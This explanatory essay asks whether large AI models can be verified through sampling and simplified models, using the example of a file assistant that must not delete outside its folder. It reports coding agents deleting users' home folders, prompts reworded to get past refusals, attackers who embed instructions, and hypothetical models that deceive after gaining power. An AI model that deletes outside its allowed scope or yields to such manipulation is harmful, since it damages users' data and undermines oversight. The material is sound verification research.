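# Whether the behaviour of large AI models can be verified through simplified models and sampling

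## What behavioural verification means and why every case cannot be checked

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. It is in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network on vast amounts of data rather than by writing rules, so nobody can find out what the model will do by reading its code. Many of these models now work as agents. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the commands that the model writes, so the model can edit files, browse the web or start other programs.

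Behavioural verification means establishing that a model's behaviour satisfies a stated property over a stated set of inputs. This is difficult for inputs nobody has tried. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask for auditable evidence that a model will keep meeting its requirements on inputs absent from its training data. They distinguish testing, which compares outputs with expected results, from formal verification, which proves a mathematical property.

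Suppose an assistant works on a programmer's computer and must never delete files outside its working folder. This rule is easy to state, and real agents have broken it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among the 207 reports that showed confirmed harm or a working attack, 39% involved deletion and 42% involved harm outside the project. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", which the command line reads as the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder. Public reports show that the failure happens but not how often, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

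### The system, the property and the inputs

A claim about behaviour must specify the system it describes, and the model is only one part of that system. In July 2026 users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, had deleted their files. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind the coding agent Codex, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. Sottiaux wrote that the deletions mostly occurred when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model then tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the variable that holds the path of the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder by mistake. A sandbox is a barrier outside the model that limits which files a command can reach, so one that blocked access to the home folder would have prevented its deletion.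 The claim "It never deletes files outside its folder" can therefore be false of a model alone but true of the same model running in a sandbox. The claim must also describe the sandbox as people actually run it, because Zhong and colleagues found that most harnesses either leave it off by default or offer to rerun a blocked command without it.

A language model's output also depends on chance. The model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, usually drawing each at random from probabilities it has computed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as agents, five times on each task, with this randomness set to zero where possible. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to solve it every time. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and server load.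 One successful run on an input therefore does not show that the next will succeed.

The property has to concern what happens to the files, not the wording of the commands. Zhong and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks the deletion command "rm" still allows "unlink", "find -delete", Python's "os.remove" and many others. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) check a related rule automatically. They compare the set of files in a code repository before and after the agent's run, and count a violation if any file has disappeared without the task requiring it. For the assistant in the example, the comparison would cover every file outside the working folder. Such a check is exact but covers only missing files, so an agent that empties a file passes it. Unwanted writing was even more common than deletion in Zhong and colleagues' reports, at 44%.

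Testing a related property does not replace testing the property itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes a test of accidental data-destructive actions, which measures whether the model can work without overwriting user changes that the testers have planted in its environment. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.83 for avoidance, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Deletion outside the folder could be more common than these scores suggest, or far rarer.

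A model's input is everything that reaches it, including the user's request, the files it opens, the output of its commands and the web pages it reads. Dangerous inputs can look harmless. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, OpenAI warns that an ordinary instruction such as "clean the folder" can mask operations that lead to data loss. In 21 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, the cause was an instruction that an attacker had embedded in material the agent processed.

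Write X for the stated set of inputs, and q(x) for the probability that the system violates the property on input x. The failure set F contains every x in X on which a violation can happen, that is, on which q(x) > 0. A reference distribution D gives each input a probability of turning up, and the failure rate relative to D is

p = Σ D(x) · q(x), summed over all x in X.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on the choice of D. In Do and colleagues' benchmark, an agent that combined the smolagents harness with GPT-5, a model from 2025, made unrequested deletions in none of the code-writing tasks and in 24% of the file-management tasks. The agent's failure rate in use depends on the mix of tasks its users give it, so neither figure alone establishes it.

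### The number of possible inputs

Suppose that the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and that a prompt has 100 of them. Each position can hold any token, so the number of prompts is

100,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰.

A machine that checked 10²⁴ prompts a second for a billion years would check about 3 × 10⁴⁰, or one in every 3 × 10⁴⁵⁹ possible prompts. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain, which is still far too many to check.

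A message of 100 tokens is only a short paragraph. A conversation with ten user messages of that length has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of user messages, not counting the model's replies. With random decoding, each of those conversations can also branch at every token the model writes. When the model uses tools, the outcome also depends on the state of the disk and of anything else the agent can reach. A session may run to hundreds of rounds in which the result of one command becomes input for the next.

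Engineers can sometimes prove that a system works correctly even when it has too many possible inputs to check one by one. For example, there are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, about 3 × 10³⁸, but the regular structure of an adder circuit lets engineers prove that it adds every pair correctly. Nobody yet knows how to find a comparable structure in a large trained network for a property like "deletes no files outside the folder", and some writers argue that no finite body of evidence could ever certify such a model.

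### Three claims of different strength

People who say that someone has verified a model may have any of three claims in mind.

The universal claim is that the system fails on no input in X, so that F is empty. Read strictly, this is almost impossible to establish for a model that draws its tokens at random, because ordinary sampling gives some probability, however small, to every token, and therefore to a command that deletes the wrong file. Claiming that the system never fails requires making the model always take its most probable token, treating probabilities below some threshold as zero, or putting a barrier outside the model.

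The rate claim is that the failure rate p lies below some bound ε under a stated reference distribution. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol come close to this form. Before the release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI describes the reference distribution fairly explicitly as a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations, without images or other media, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way, the simulated rates differed from those in real traffic by a median factor of 1.2, with larger errors mostly in the rarer categories. The forecast for the new model is an estimate rather than a bound, which would need a margin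 of error and a confidence level. Even a low rate can mean many failures, since 8.6 in 100,000 comes to 86,000 in a billion turns.

The attacker claim is that no attacker with given means can find a member of F. The means include the attacker's access to the system, skill, computing power and number of attempts. OpenAI reports that it spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many different requests. That figure measures one searcher's effort, so it supports a claim about attackers only if we also assume that nobody outside OpenAI will search longer or more cleverly.

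If the universal claim holds, so do the rate claim and the attacker claim over the same inputs. But a system can satisfy the rate claim and fail the attacker claim, because a failure that occurs once in a billion ordinary requests may be triggered by one odd phrase, which an attacker who knows it can type every time. The attacker claim implies the rate claim only for a very simple kind of attacker. An attacker who can only draw n inputs from D and run each once finds a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a limit on this attacker's success also limits p. A limit on the success of an attacker who tries a few clever prompts does not bound the rate of failures in ordinary use.

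Published measurements do not always fit one of these forms. Rabanser and colleagues study only natural variation and incidental faults, not attacks, and they report safety violations separately because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in September 2026, as "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as causing data loss, which could be true at almost any absolute rate.

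Whether simplified models and sampling can verify the behaviour of a large AI model therefore depends on the claim someone wants to establish. A team choosing between two coding assistants may need to know only how often each one fails. A bank that lets an assistant read email from strangers needs to know how the assistant behaves when an attacker writes the email.

### How many published safety claims are testable

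Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, tried to turn developers' own safety statements into tests. They used the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and covered only mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias. Software extracted 178 candidate statements, and three researchers independently judged each one, which left 56 safety claims. An outsider could test 29 of these by sending prompts to the model (20 of 31 for Claude, 9 of 25 for GPT-5.5). Of the other 27, 18 concerned internal behaviour or evaluation procedures that an outsider cannot observe or reproduce. Another 6 concerned one component or configuration in isolation, such as a guardrail, and no prompt could objectively confirm or contradict the last 3.

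A testable claim may still go untested because no available prompt exercises the behaviour it describes. The researchers selected 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse, and judged whether any of them tested each claim. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had such a prompt. A switch from refusing to complying would count as evidence against 11 of the 29, and the prompts covered 9 of those 11.

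Moshood and colleagues then reworded the prompts automatically in seven ways, including swapping in synonyms and replacing one ethnic or religious group with another, and sent 1,836 variants to both models. Claude had refused 94 of the 97 original prompts and GPT-5.5 had refused 93. Three automatic classifiers flagged, by majority vote, 312 cases in which a model refused the original and complied with a variant. Human reviewers confirmed 19 of them. In 159 of the 312 cases the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in 94 others the model had not really complied. The 19 confirmed cases contradicted 6 of the 9 covered claims.

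How much this damages the claims depends on how they are read. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all inputs, but not a claim about how often a behaviour occurs. The 19 cases come from about 3,400 trials in which a model received a variant of a prompt it had refused, or roughly 0.6%. Because a program generated the variants, that percentage is not a failure rate for any population of users. In Moshood and colleagues' opening example, Anthropic wrote that a certain habit of Claude's "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", in a system card passage about results on one question-answering benchmark. The counterexample is a request for ethnic slurs, which Claude answered. Moshood and colleagues read Anthropic's clause as general, but a defender of the system card could fairly reply that it covered only the benchmark's questions. Anthropic did not specify which inputs the clause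 covered, so neither reading is clearly correct.

The count of 19 could also be too low, since reviewers looked only at cases that the classifiers had flagged. The reviewers agreed only moderately on whether refusal was the right test for a given claim (Fleiss' kappa of 0.457, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For the three covered claims that survived, Moshood and colleagues report "no counterexample observed" and decline to call them verified.

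### Verification, validation and the substitutes for checking every case

Simulation scientists use "verification" in another sense. In the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), verification checks that a computation accurately solves a model's equations, and validation checks that the model accurately represents reality. In an ocean simulation, verification deals with the error from dividing the water into a grid, while validation deals with the error from leaving out a physical process. Both checks make sense only for stated quantities of interest, because a model can approximate one quantity well and another badly. Validation also gives direct information only about the conditions that the observations cover.

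From here on, verification means behavioural verification. As in simulation, validation means comparing a model's predictions with observations of the real system for a stated use. When a simpler model stands in for a language model, the language model is the real system and the simpler model needs validation. A simpler model that correctly predicts how many deletion commands the file assistant issues in a day might be useless for predicting which folders they affect.

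Nobody can check 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts, so evidence has to come from other methods. Abstraction replaces the system with a simplified model that has few enough states or variables to analyse completely. Sampling runs the system itself on inputs drawn from a reference distribution and estimates the failure rate from the results. Targeted tests run the system where failure seems likely or could do serious harm, for instance in a project that contains a file named "~".

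## The argument that finite evidence can never certify a model

Arvan (2025), a philosopher, argues that researchers can never reliably show that a language model is aligned, meaning that it behaves in line with human values. His opinion article for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, summarises a proof he published in the journal *AI & Society*.

According to this argument, people can put a language model into an unlimited number of situations, so whatever evidence researchers collect covers only a tiny part of them. Infinitely many goals that the model might have learned would produce exactly that evidence, and infinitely many of those goals would lead to bad behaviour in situations the researchers haven't tested. Researchers therefore cannot determine from the evidence which goal the model has, and they may find out only when the model does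 harm.

Arvan compares two rules. The first is to tell humans the truth, and the second is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie after that. Every observation from before that date fits both rules. The date has passed without any such event, which eliminates the second rule but not versions of it with later dates.

### How many situations there are and what the evidence covers

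Arvan calls the number of possible prompts and situations "uncountably large". For a deployed model the number is finite, because the vocabulary and the length of the input are both limited, and events in the outside world can affect the model only through its input. The number of functions the network could have learned is also finite. Arvan puts ChatGPT at roughly 1.75 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers). If each takes up 16 bits, there are 2 to the power of 28 trillion possible settings, each of which computes one function. Tests can cover only a negligible fraction of so many possibilities, so the correction barely weakens the argument. The correction does matter for some theorems about unverifiable AI, which hold only for machines with unlimited memory.

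The claim that evidence covers only a tiny subset of possible situations is true of tests. As Arvan points out, no language model has ever had power over humanity, so researchers can only simulate that situation and hope the results carry over to the real one.

But tests are not the only possible evidence. In an online discussion of the infinite-alternatives argument, one commenter replied with the example of Intel's division circuits. Like adders, these have too many possible inputs to test, so nobody could trust them if a finite set of observations were the only possible evidence. After a faulty circuit led to a recall that cost Intel $475 million in 1994, the company turned to formal verification. The commenter also mentioned the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects ordinary code that might use memory after releasing it, so programmers need not test for that error.

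The best reply is that a proof about the circuit can follow the engineers' design, whereas training produced the language model's weights without a design. Researchers can read every weight, so in one sense they have complete evidence about the function, but they cannot yet work out the model's behaviour from the weights. Interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a network represent, does not yet solve this problem, because researchers usually label a part by observing which inputs activate it, and those inputs are also a sample.

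### What rules out the rival hypotheses

Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of observations. Every fall observed so far is consistent with a law under which gravity stops in 2030. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem famous with the invented colour "grue". An object is grue if it is first examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.

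Physicists ignore a law of gravity that stops in 2030 because nothing else in physics gives that year any significance, and because the ordinary law has held across a very wide range of conditions. Testers have some similar grounds for doubting that a trained network will change its behaviour on an arbitrary date. Its weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it, and it has no clock, so a rule that changes on a certain date can operate only if the input contains the date or a clue to it. Testers can check for such a rule by putting a false date in the prompt, although this fails if the model can detect that the date is false. Ordinary training also does not favour such a change.

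But training does produce some rivals. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, cites an experiment with agents that learned to play a video game called CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. The agents learned to go to the end rather than to get the coin, but this made no difference until the conditions changed. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" are about equally simple, so a preference for simple hypotheses would not have revealed which one the agents had learned.

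Two rules for the file assistant are rivals of this kind: "never delete anything outside the working folder" and "never delete anything outside the working folder, except by mistake while redefining HOME". Every test in which the assistant does not redefine HOME fits both rules, but the deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI explained them, fit only the second.

Underdetermination is therefore a real problem for trained networks, though a narrower one than Arvan describes. Testers can ignore a rule that changes on an arbitrary date about as safely as physicists can, but they need to consider rules that training might plausibly have produced or that someone might have planted by tampering with the training data. For any such rule they think of, they can look for an input for which it and the intended rule give different outputs. However, nobody has a complete list of these rules, because training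 has side effects that developers do not foresee.

### Certainty and justified confidence

Arvan concludes that "we can never know" whether a model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until after it misbehaves. If knowing requires certainty, this is correct, but we also can never know in that sense whether a bridge or a medicine is safe. The same limit applies to Arvan's own proposal to control AI as societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour, because any claim that deterrence will work on a language model is also a prediction about future behaviour from finite evidence.

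If knowing requires only justified confidence, the argument needs more than a large number of rivals. Let H be the hypothesis that the model follows the intended rule, R a rival that agrees with H on every test, and E the test results. Bayes' theorem gives

P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] · [P(E | H) / P(E | R)].

H and R predict the same results, so the last ratio is 1 and the tests don't change the odds between them. This part of Arvan's argument is sound. But R may still be improbable. Infinitely many rivals can have a total probability of only 1%, for example if someone assigns 0.01/2 to the first, 0.01/4 to the next, 0.01/8 to the one after that, and so on.

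In a stronger version of the argument, misalignment must be far more probable than alignment because misaligned functions vastly outnumber aligned ones. That would follow if training were equally likely to produce any function, which it is not. But nobody knows enough about training to justify the figure of 1% either. The disagreement is about what researchers may assume about training before they see any test results.

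A claim about a model's failure rate avoids much of this disagreement. If a model fails on more than one in a thousand inputs from the reference distribution, it has less than a 1% chance of passing 5,000 independent tests drawn from that distribution, since 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.007. This holds whichever function the network has learned, so the tester does not need to assign probabilities to rival functions. A model that lies only after gaining power would pass these tests, and the claim about its failure rate would still be true, because that situation hardly ever occurs in the reference distribution. Arvan's argument counts against extending the result to conditions that the distribution leaves out.

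Another commenter conceded that permanent alignment is impossible, as anything permanent probably is, but expected this to matter only in some billions of years. That may be a good answer to the fear that an AI's goals will slowly drift, but it does not address the case where a model already follows the wrong rule and has not yet received the input that reveals it.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal states the pessimistic case as a theorem. Let θ be a network's parameters, f_θ the function it computes, and A*(θ) a score between 0 and 1 that measures how aligned the network is. Agarwal doubts that anyone can define such a score but assumes one for the sake of argument. A verifier examines the network and declares it aligned or unaligned. The theorem concerns three properties that a verifier might have, where δ is a stated tolerance.

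- Soundness: if the verifier declares a network aligned, then A*(θ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Generality: the verifier declares every network with A*(θ) ≥ 1 − δ aligned, and its verdict covers all possible inputs.
- Tractability: the verifier finishes in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the network.

According to the theorem, a verifier can have any two of the three properties but not all three. Agarwal illustrates soundness with generality using a network of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function on each, so a verifier can check a simple property region by region. This may take impossibly long, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the depth of the network. The other two pairs can be achieved trivially by fast verifiers, one that rejects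 every network and so never certifies a bad one, and one that approves every network and so misses no good one. Agarwal's more realistic examples are a solver limited to a bounded range of inputs and a learned score that stands in for human approval.

For each pair of properties, the proof gives a barrier that rules out the third. The computational barrier is that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

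The barrier of unidentifiable internals arises because a network can change inside while its behaviour stays the same. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connecting weights, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orderings, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶. Agarwal argues that a sound verifier must give the same verdict on networks that compute the same function, although one may be aligned and another not. It would then have to either certify the misaligned network or reject the aligned one.

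This part of the paper contradicts itself. Agarwal requires alignment to be a semantic property, one that depends only on the mapping from inputs to outputs. The main theorem also assumes that two networks with the same mapping can have different alignment scores. No score meets both conditions, so the theorem as stated applies to nothing. A defender could use one notion of alignment for the computational barrier and another for the argument about internals, but the barriers would no longer form a single trilemma.

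The evidence does not support the second assumption either. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the end of the level behave alike in training but differently once the coin moves, so they do not compute the same function. Two networks that agree on every input also agree in every new situation. Further training could make some such pairs behave differently, though a network with swapped units is only a relabelled copy and would train in the same way. Behavioural verification concerns only what a system does, so it does not face this barrier.

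The barrier of finite evidence is a formal version of Arvan's argument. A fast verifier can query a network only finitely many times, and Agarwal constructs two networks that give the same answers to those queries and differ elsewhere. The construction assumes that the verifier learns about the network only through a finite set of evaluations, but a verifier that reads the weights can sometimes prove a claim about infinitely many inputs at once. If the last layer multiplies everything by zero, inspecting that layer is enough to prove that the output never varies. Agarwal's own introduction gives the example of a sorting program, which people can prove correct for every list.

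The definition of generality is also stricter than safety requires. It requires a check to cover all inputs and to pass every good network. A bank that buys an assistant needs the coverage, but it can accept a check that rejects some good assistants. Rust's compiler is such a check, since it rejects some programs that would never misuse memory. Agarwal acknowledges that verification becomes possible again if some wrongful rejections are accepted, but the word "generality" makes this easy to miss.

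Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a way to get full coverage without analysing the network. A separate program, the judge, checks each output before release and replaces any that fail with a harmless default. The combined system then passes the judge's check on every input, provided that the model always finishes its computation. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. A judge for "behaves in line with human values" may be impossible to build, but a sandbox can do much the same job for the file rule.

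### Rice's theorem and finite machines

The claim of undecidability rests on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program has it.

For any program M and input i, we can write a new program that runs M on i in a container where M can't touch any files, and then deletes a file outside the working folder. The new program breaks the rule against deleting such files if and only if M eventually stops on i. A verifier that worked on every program could therefore tell whether any program stops on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Several papers apply such results to AI, including *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues,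 2021).

The theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. One online commenter observed that it also applies to the programs of a programmable calculator, yet engineers can still prove things about a given calculator. Melo and colleagues, who use Rice's theorem to show that alignment is undecidable, stress that the result concerns an arbitrary AI. They recommend building systems from components with proven properties rather than verifying whatever training produces.

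Rice's theorem also requires unbounded computation. The results that Agarwal cites to apply it to language models assume unlimited numerical precision or let the model read or write text of any length. A deployed model has fixed precision and a limited context. Melo, Máximo and colleagues note in their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, that if the input has L bits, a verifier could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. The question is therefore decidable, although checking every input is infeasible in practice. The preprint adds that an agent's outer loop can make the question undecidable again, because nothing guarantees that the loop will end. Limiting the number of steps makes it decidable.

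*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) offers the best reply to the point about finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can settle the question for any single finite system, but cites a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI that rewrites itself needs that wider guarantee, because nobody knows which system it will become. The paper also gives a related theorem that no algorithm can decide in general whether the next self-modification will preserve safety.

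The rejoinder has force against systems that rewrite themselves without limits, but the file assistant has fixed weights and a fixed harness, and its developers can examine each new version before release. Developers could also restrict a self-modifying system to changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, but many users would accept that loss.

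Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, also find undecidability hard to apply to real models and propose another limit. They treat a model's answer as a series of guesses about which tokens belong to the safest response, and ask how many wrong guesses even the best strategy may have to make. Under a standard assumption about hard problems, no fast algorithm can calculate or even approximate that number from the set of safe responses. This rules out one way of predicting mistakes in advance, but it is still possible to run the model and count them.

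### Worst-case hardness

A finite problem can still be too hard to solve. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete. For such a problem, anyone given an input that causes a failure can quickly confirm it, but no known method can always prove quickly that no such input exists.

Such results describe the hardest cases. Agarwal notes that solvers for neural networks are practical for moderate-sized systems and restricted kinds of property, although they are exponential in the worst case. Large language models may well be among the hard cases, and nobody has shown that they are easy. This is a reason for pessimism about current tools, but it does not prove that verifying a given model is infeasible.

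Yao explicitly assumes that a system counts as safe only if it is proven to cause no catastrophe on any input, so the results concern the claim that a system is safe on every input. Yao says that they extend to systems with some tolerance for error, but the paper's definition of "ε-robust safety" does not provide such a tolerance. It requires that for every input, all inputs within a distance ε also lead to safe outcomes. Since every input is within that distance of itself, the condition demands safety on every input, whatever the value of ε. Hardness results for that condition do not carry over to a claim that the system fails on fewer than one input in a thousand.

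Yao also offers an argument that doesn't use complexity theory, the "Enumeration Paradox". Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for a task. Yao argues that teaching a model to be safe would require a comprehensive set of examples, and that choosing those examples would require the same complete rules. But nobody can write down all the rules for recognising cats either, and networks still learn to do it, imperfectly, from incomplete examples. The paradox is therefore an argument against perfect safety, and it doesn't establish how small the failure rate can be. Some safety rules are also easy to write down, including the one about the working folder.

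Yao argues more convincingly that society will tolerate less error as systems become more capable of harm. If the tolerance were one failure in a billion inputs, 95% confidence that a model met it would require about three billion random tests without a failure. Plain sampling may then become impractical, even though it remains mathematically possible.

### What the impossibility results leave open

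The theorems rule out a method that can correctly decide, for any model, whether it is safe on every input. They do not rule out a universal claim about a system designed to make that claim provable, a claim restricted to a stated range of inputs, or a claim about the rate of failure. Agarwal writes that statistical testing on independent inputs can bound the probability of failure by some ε at a stated level of confidence, but adds that such a bound should not be presented as a certificate.

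A developer can combine these claims. For the file assistant, the developer might prove that the sandbox blocks every deletion outside the working folder, whatever command the model writes. They could also use random sampling to estimate how often the assistant deletes something inside the folder that the user wanted to keep.

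## When a simpler model can stand in for a complex system

An abstraction begins with a map π that assigns each detailed state x to a coarse state π(x). Usually many detailed states share the same coarse state. For the file assistant, a detailed state might be the full text of the session plus the contents of the disk. The coarse state might record only whether any file outside the working folder has gone missing.

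The system also changes over time. Let φ be the rule that takes it from one detailed state to the next, and ψ a rule that takes one coarse state to the next. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, give the condition under which the coarse states form a complete description of their own:

π(φ(x)) = ψ(π(x)) for every detailed state x.

An analyst can run the real system for one step and then simplify the result, or simplify the starting state first and then run the simple model. If the two results always agree, the simple model is enough to predict the system's future simplified states, and the details can be ignored. If they don't, Atay and colleagues suggest measuring the largest gap between the two results over the states of interest.

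### Exact, sound and fitted models

In an exact aggregation, the condition holds without error, so a proof or failure in either model applies to the other, and the probabilities match. The groups must also separate states that differ in the property being checked. If an analyst puts a state with a missing file in the same group as one with all files intact, the analyst can't use the simple model to check whether files go missing.

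A sound abstraction, also called an over-approximation, includes every behaviour of the original and usually some extra ones. If the abstraction cannot break a rule, neither can the original. A violation in the abstraction may be one of the extra behaviours, so it does not prove that the original can break the rule. An analyst who wants a probability gets a range that is certain to contain the true value.

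A surrogate is a model fitted to examples of the original's behaviour. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) describes one, which statisticians call an emulator, that predicts how long a simulated bowling ball takes to fall for any height and strength of gravity, after being fitted to only 20 runs of the simulation. A proof about a surrogate, or a failure found in one, does not by itself carry over to the original. The analyst knows only how accurate the surrogate was in the cases where someone compared the two, and may expect similar accuracy in similar conditions. According to the National Research Council, nobody has rigorously defined how similar the conditions have to be. A small classifier that correctly predicted the file assistant's deletions in 99% of past sessions could still be wrong about every session in which the assistant deleted the home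 folder.

### When the states of a Markov chain can be merged

For systems that involve chance, mathematicians have worked out when merging is exact. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Write P(x, y) for the probability of moving from x to y. Atay and colleagues restate a theorem from John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's textbook on the subject. The grouped chain is again a Markov chain, whatever the starting point, if and only if for every pair of groups B and C the sum

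Σ P(x, y), taken over all y in C,

is the same for every x in B. Every detailed state in a group must have the same total probability of moving to each other group. A chain that meets this condition is lumpable.

Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz. After a sunny day, the next day is rainy or snowy, with probability 1/2 each. After a rainy or snowy day, the weather stays the same with probability 1/2 and changes to each of the other two types with probability 1/4. A simpler model can merge rain and snow into "bad weather", because each leads to sun with probability 1/4 and to more bad weather with probability 3/4. It cannot merge sun and rain, because the probability of snow the next day is 1/2 after sun but only 1/4 after rain.

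Terminology varies, but *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (2026) calls the condition just given "ordinary lumpability" and uses "exact lumpability" for a different condition, which concerns movement into each state. Two useless groupings always satisfy the ordinary condition, one that leaves each state on its own and one that puts all the states together. Useful groupings are hard to find. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) points out that checking every grouping in turn soon becomes hopeless, since a chain with only 20 states has more than 51 trillion of them.

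The theorem applies to language models. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain with roughly Tᴷ states. Each state is a text that fits in the window. Each new token lengthens the text until the window is full, after which the oldest token drops out. A vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three give 14 states, and the researchers could write down the whole table of probabilities for a small trained network. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, they count about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, while the training text contained 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. For an agent, the state would also have to include the disk and anything else that can affect what the model reads next.

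Such a chain is unlikely to be exactly lumpable. Two prompts that mean the same thing would need equal probabilities of leading to each group, and a trained network will rarely produce the same numbers for two different texts. A coarser chain can be exact if the set-up discards the history. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model that repeatedly rephrases a sentence, or translates it into another language and back. Each call contains only the latest sentence and a fixed instruction, so whole sentences can serve as states without error, although there are still far too many to list.

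### An average that hides a dangerous state

Suppose that the file assistant has made a temporary folder and is about to clean up. In state A, the variable HOME points to the temporary folder. In state B, it still points to the user's real home folder. A monitor that sees only the assistant's messages can't tell A from B. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the clean-up command deletes a file outside the working folder with probability 0.001 in A and 0.1 in B, and that the assistant is in A 99% of the time. An analyst who merges the two states gets a failure rate of

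0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199.

This is the correct failure rate under a reference distribution with 99% of cases in A. But the chain is not lumpable under this merger, because A and B have different probabilities of leading to a deletion. Anyone who can steer the assistant into B can raise the failure rate to 0.1, about 50 times the average, so it would be wrong to offer the average as a guarantee.

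The merged model can be wrong even when nobody interferes. Suppose the assistant runs 100 such commands in a session and stays in the same state, A or B, unless a deletion ends the session. Applying the merged rate 100 times gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.99801¹⁰⁰, or 18.1%, but the true figure is 10.4%. Sessions in state B nearly always fail early, so a session that has survived 50 commands is almost certainly in A and safer than the merged rate implies. The merged model cannot represent this because its single state does not record how long the session has survived.

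Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, show how to put a limit on such errors. They add up the absolute differences between the true probabilities of the detailed states and the probabilities reconstructed from the merged model. After k steps,

total error ≤ starting error + k × (largest error added in one step).

In the example, each step adds at most 0.00196 to the total error, so 100 steps add at most 0.196. The error in any single event's probability is at most half the total, here 9.8 percentage points. The bound places the true failure probability between 8.3% and 27.9%, which is correct but not very informative. If the session starts in B, the starting error alone is 1.98 out of a possible 2, and the bound rules out almost nothing. An approximate merger can therefore have a guaranteed error bound, but the bound depends on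 knowing how likely each detailed state is at the start. It also weakens with every step, and an agent may take thousands of steps.

A sound abstraction of A and B replaces the average with the interval from 0.001 to 0.1. Engineers call a chain with such intervals an interval Markov chain. *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) explains that the intervals account for states in the same group that may have different probabilities. In *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023), an imaginary adversary chooses the true probabilities from within the intervals. The analyst computes the lowest and highest chance of failure that any choice can produce, which for 100 commands are 9.5% and 99.997%.

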